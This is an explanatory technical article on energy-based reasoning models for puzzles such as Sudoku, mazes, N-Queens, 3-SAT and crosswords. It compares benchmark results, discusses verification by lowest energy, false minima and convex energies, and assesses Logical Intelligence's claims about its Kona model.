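The Sudoku-Extreme benchmark provides 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles, each with a single solution. Chen and colleagues made 1,000 variants of each training puzzle using changes that keep it valid. The table compares EBRs with looped networks that do not descend an energy function, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Method | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme, one sample | Sudoku-Extreme, several samples | Maze-Hard, one sample |
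|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7M | 87.4% | – | 85.3% |
| GRAM | 10M | 86.6% | 96.1% (20) | – |
| EqR | 5–7M | 93.0% | 99.8% (128) | – |
| Looped Flows | 5–7M | 97.9% | 99.3% (5) | 86.7% |
| EBR | 1.8M | 99.4% | 99.9% (5) | 87.4% |

On Sudoku, the EBR also used 345 times less computation than EqR to reach about the same accuracy. This is roughly the product of three savings, since the EBR ran 8 searches instead of 128 (a factor of 16), stopped most of them early (a factor of 10.8) and used half as much computation per round (a factor of 2). With the chosen threshold, early stopping cut the average search from 64 rounds to 5.6 without lowering accuracy, but with a much looser threshold, single-sample accuracy fell to 74%.

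The lead on mazes is no larger than the variation between training runs. The benchmark also accepts only one shortest path, even when a maze has several. When Chen and colleagues counted any shortest path as correct, the EBR's accuracy was 94.1%.

Other puzzles have many solutions. In the N-Queens test, the program receives a board with some queens in place and has to add the rest so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. On 10 × 10 boards, 20 samples from an EBR found 92.0% of the distinct solutions that 20 samples could find, compared with 57.5% for GRAM. Under GRAM's slightly different definition of coverage, the EBR scored 89.3%. These EBRs had 7.1 million parameters and took more computation to train than GRAM.

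Much of the success on puzzles with several solutions came from the choice of training target. Training that always compares the answer with one stored solution penalises other valid answers. Chen and colleagues instead ran two searches at once, trained on the more accurate one, and compared its answer with the nearest valid solution. On 8 × 8 boards, single-sample accuracy was 65% with ordinary training, 72% when training used the better of two searches, and 100% when it also used the nearest solution as the target.

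### Selection by lowest energy

To test whether an energy can reduce the selection shortfall, Chen and colleagues ran several searches on each Sudoku puzzle and compared ways of choosing among the results. Choosing the lowest-energy answer was more accurate than choosing the one with the smallest slope or the most settled state, and nearly as accurate as using an oracle verifier.

Their accuracy figures show how small the shortfall must have been. Pass@8 cannot exceed 100%, so the distance from 100% is an upper limit.

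| Maximum rounds | One sample | Lowest energy of eight | Verification gain | Selection shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0% | 99.6% | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With short searches, choosing by energy removed about 95% of the errors. This is strong evidence that the learned energy can be used to identify correct Sudoku solutions, but the conditions were favourable because a single sample was already right 92% of the time. A majority vote might also have worked well, but the comparison does not include one. The hardest case for a verifier, where only one candidate in a hundred is correct, would also have been rare.

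The energy is also unnecessary for this choice, because a short program can check whether a grid follows the rules and matches the given digits. That program is an oracle verifier and needs almost no compute. The result matters mainly because a network learned to do the same job without being given the rules.

On mazes, choosing among five samples by energy raised accuracy only from 94.1% to 94.8%, counting any shortest path as correct. Without the oracle's accuracy for those samples, it is unclear whether the energy ranked the samples poorly or all five searches tended to fail on the same mazes.

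### What the ablations isolate

Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the EBR one at a time to find out which ones mattered, training each variant once. They started from a version that ran a single search at a time during training.

| Version | One sample | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| EBR | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
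| Learned stopping score instead of convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |

The 39-point drop without the energy is the best evidence in any of these studies that an energy itself improves a model. The version without the energy kept the same training procedure and nearly the same number of parameters, but its network output the next state directly. The OpenEBFM experiments lacked this kind of control.

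However, the drop does not measure the advantage of energies over looped networks in general. The researchers designed the noise, rescaling and convergence loss for energy descent, and a direct update may need different ones. The version without the energy also did less computation per step. TRM, a larger network with a direct update and its own training method, scored 87.4%, and Looped Flows reached 97.9%.

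The convergence loss calls for similar caution, because its measured benefit depends on what replaces it. Accuracy fell to 45.32% when training had no signal for when an answer was finished, but a learned stopping score, as in TRM, brought it back to 92.42%. The convergence loss improved accuracy by 6.5 points over that alternative.

### Adding energies to solve larger puzzles

Chen and colleagues trained a separate EBR for each board size. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, instead learned an energy for a single constraint and reused it throughout a puzzle. If $E$ scores one constraint and $y_k$ is the part of the answer that constraint $k$ covers, the energy of the whole answer is

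$$E_{\text{total}}(y) = \sum_k E(x_k, y_k).$$

A larger puzzle only adds more terms, so the network needs no retraining.

For the eight-queens puzzle, a small network trained on the eight rows of a single solved board learned to give low energy to a row with one queen and high energy to a row with none or two. To solve a board, the program adds up this energy over every row, column and diagonal. This sum wrongly penalizes empty diagonals, which the rules allow. A board has 15 diagonals in each direction and only 8 queens, so no solution can satisfy every term. Still, correct boards had the lowest average energy, at 130.8, compared with 137.3 for boards with one misplaced queen and 151.4 for random boards.

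Plain gradient descent often gets stuck on such a surface, so Oarga and Du ran many searches in parallel. At each step, the program copies the searches with low energy, drops those with high energy, adds noise to the remaining ones and moves them toward lower energy. With 8 parallel searches, 9 of 100 attempts produced a valid board. That rose to 87 with 128 searches and 97 with 1,024. The best of the other neural solvers produced 41, but it was also trained on only one solved board, and such solvers normally need large and varied training sets.

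They also tested 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Seven of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables satisfy it, and the network learned to give the eighth a higher energy. The program solved 91 of 100 problems with 20 variables and 91 clauses, but only 43 of 100 with 50 variables and 218 clauses. The best other neural solver solved 58 and 37. Using the summed energy, the program solved 57 of the 20-variable problems at first, and further training on complete solved problems raised this to 91.

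On the larger problems, answers satisfied 99.6% of the clauses on average, leaving less than one unsatisfied, yet most answers were wrong. Conventional SAT solvers, which use no learned energy, solve random problems of this size almost instantly.

### False minima

A search can fail because it stops in a *false minimum*, a point that is lower than everything near it but not the lowest overall. Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, show with a simple example how adding energies can produce one. Let one constraint accept both $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let another prefer $y=1$:

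$$E(y) = (y^2-1)^2 + 0.1\,(y-1)^2.$$

The energy has a global minimum of 0 at $y=1$ and a local minimum of 0.39 at about $y=-0.95$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the local minimum whenever it starts below about $-0.05$. The first constraint alone had two solutions, and adding the second ruled one out but left a local minimum near it.

Roketlishvili and colleagues avoid such traps by making every constraint's energy convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two points on its surface. A sum of convex energies is also convex and has no false minima, so gradient descent can find the lowest point without parallel searches to escape from traps. Their method solved all 100 eight-queens boards with 64 starting points. Oarga and Du originally reported solving 97, but their public code solved 75 when Roketlishvili and colleagues ran it. Compared with Oarga and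 Du's method, Roketlishvili's left fewer conflicts in all eight families of graph-colouring problems but satisfied slightly fewer clauses on 3-SAT.

Convexity causes a different problem when a puzzle has several solutions. In the two-cell row, both "1, 2" and "2, 1" are valid. If a convex energy gives both the lowest value, it must give the same value to their average, which is a 50% chance of each digit in each cell. If the program stops at this average, it still has to pick digits, and choosing each cell separately may give "1, 1". Roketlishvili and colleagues add a small random preference and try several starting points to make a valid choice more likely. They acknowledge that convexity does not make the puzzles easy. A method that could always quickly construct a convex energy whose lowest point translated reliably into a solution would solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

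The lowest-energy answer can also be wrong because the network learned the wrong energy. In an early version of the maze solver, Chen and colleagues found that cells on the path could contribute negative energy. If each contributed −1, a detour of 130 cells would have a lower energy than the correct path of 111. A better search would have made this problem worse by finding the longest detours more reliably. Chen and colleagues changed the output layer to prevent negative contributions.

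Even a perfect energy may be hard to minimise, as in Pachet and Roy's construction. For 3-SAT, the number of unsatisfied clauses is a perfect energy, but finding an assignment with zero energy is the original NP-complete problem. A perfect energy therefore removes the selection shortfall but does not necessarily make a correct answer easier to generate.

### Energies built from known rules

*Energy-guided Recursive Model* does not learn its puzzle energies at all. It keeps an existing solver, EqR, and uses the rules of each puzzle to choose among its candidates. For Sudoku, the energy also uses the probabilities that EqR gives to each digit. If $p_i(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ in cell $i$, then with the simplest setting the energy is

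$$E = -\sum_{\text{rows, columns, boxes}} \log \sum_{m} \prod_{i} p_i(m_i),$$

where $m$ runs over the valid ways to arrange the nine digits. In a two-cell row, suppose the first cell is 90% likely to be a 1 and the second is 80% likely to be a 2. The valid arrangements have a total probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, which gives an energy of 0.30. If the second cell is 80% likely to be a 1 instead, the total is 0.26 and the energy is 1.35.

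For mazes and other pencil puzzles, the energy combines legal local patterns with penalties for breaking rules about the whole grid, such as leaving a path disconnected. These penalties work like those for travel plans. In the test, every method chose from the same 128 candidates.

| Puzzles | One candidate | Majority vote | EqR's learned stopping score | Rule-based energy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
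| Sudoku | 89.3% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Five kinds of pencil puzzle | 68.4% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Mazes | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

*Energy-guided Recursive Model* thus reports a selection shortfall of zero on all three, which any verifier with the complete rules should achieve. The results for the learned stopping score are more informative. On pencil puzzles, selecting by this score gained 15 points over a single candidate but still fell 4.7 points short of the oracle, so the learned score did not close the gap there.

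EqR produced no correct answer for 36 of the 301 pencil puzzles, so no method of choosing among its candidates could have solved them. Running EqR for longer did not always help. The share of mazes with at least one correct candidate fell from 99.9% after 16 rounds to 99.3% after 64.

### Logical Intelligence's Kona

The company Logical Intelligence sells energy-based reasoning as an alternative to reasoning with language models. Its *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) argues that language models commit to one token after another, learn to predict the next token instead of a consistent whole, and cannot use gradients to make small repairs to text. The company says that its model Kona produces a complete line of reasoning as a set of continuous vectors, scores all or part of it with an energy, and uses the gradient to repair the faulty parts. Language models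 would coordinate the work and translate to and from ordinary language. In January 2026, Yann LeCun joined the company's leadership, and the company announced pilot projects in the energy, manufacturing and semiconductor industries.

The main published evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in an average of 0.3 seconds. Language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% overall, and the best of them solved 6.9%. The company stopped the language models from running code because they could otherwise have written a program to solve the puzzles.

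This comparison gives little evidence about whether an energy-based formulation helps. Kona had learned Sudoku specifically, while the language models were general-purpose and had no extra training on it. TRM, GRAM and EqR, which are small specialised networks without energy descent, solve 87% to 93% of Sudoku-Extreme with one sample. Those puzzles are not the same as the ones in the Kona comparison, but specialised training could plausibly account for most of the difference between Kona and the language models.

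The company says it did not train Kona on solved puzzles. But it also mentions a separate experiment in which it trained Kona only on solutions with half the digits hidden, which suggests that it trained the main version on complete ones. There appears to be no technical paper on Kona that would settle this, and no published test by an outside group.

Logical Intelligence also cites its system Aleph's results on PutnamBench, a set of university-level mathematics problems that require formal proofs. An announcement carried by SpaceDaily describes Aleph as a tool on top of a language model, so Aleph's score is not evidence about Kona. The company advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" on its product page, *Kona 1.0*, but by its own figures Kona failed on about one Sudoku puzzle in 26.

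### From puzzles to text

These solvers depend on features that Sudoku has and most questions for a language model lack. One is a fixed format. An EBR needs one set of numbers per cell, and each search changes those numbers without adding or removing cells. A proof may take five lines or five hundred, and inserting a missing step is not a small change along the energy gradient.

Puzzles also provide plenty of solved examples. Swapping every 3 with every 7 turns one solved Sudoku into another, so 1,000 puzzles can become a million. No comparable trick turns one mathematical proof into a thousand really different ones. Chen and colleagues had 1,000 training mazes and no variants, and they suspect that this shortage of examples explains their smaller gains on mazes, but they did not test this. A company interview summarised in TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses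 Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes energy-based models as trained on data for a specific task.

Finally, a few rules completely define a correct Sudoku grid, so an answer is correct if every part obeys its rule. No such rules define a correct essay or medical diagnosis. A mathematical argument has rules, but checking an informal one first requires working out what each sentence means.

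Crosswords lie in between, because crossing letters must match exactly but whether a word fits its clue depends on meaning. Oarga and Du trained an energy function to match words to clues and summed its values across each grid. On 20 small crosswords, their solver got 80.4% of letters and 50.5% of words right, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for a language model that explored several partial solutions.
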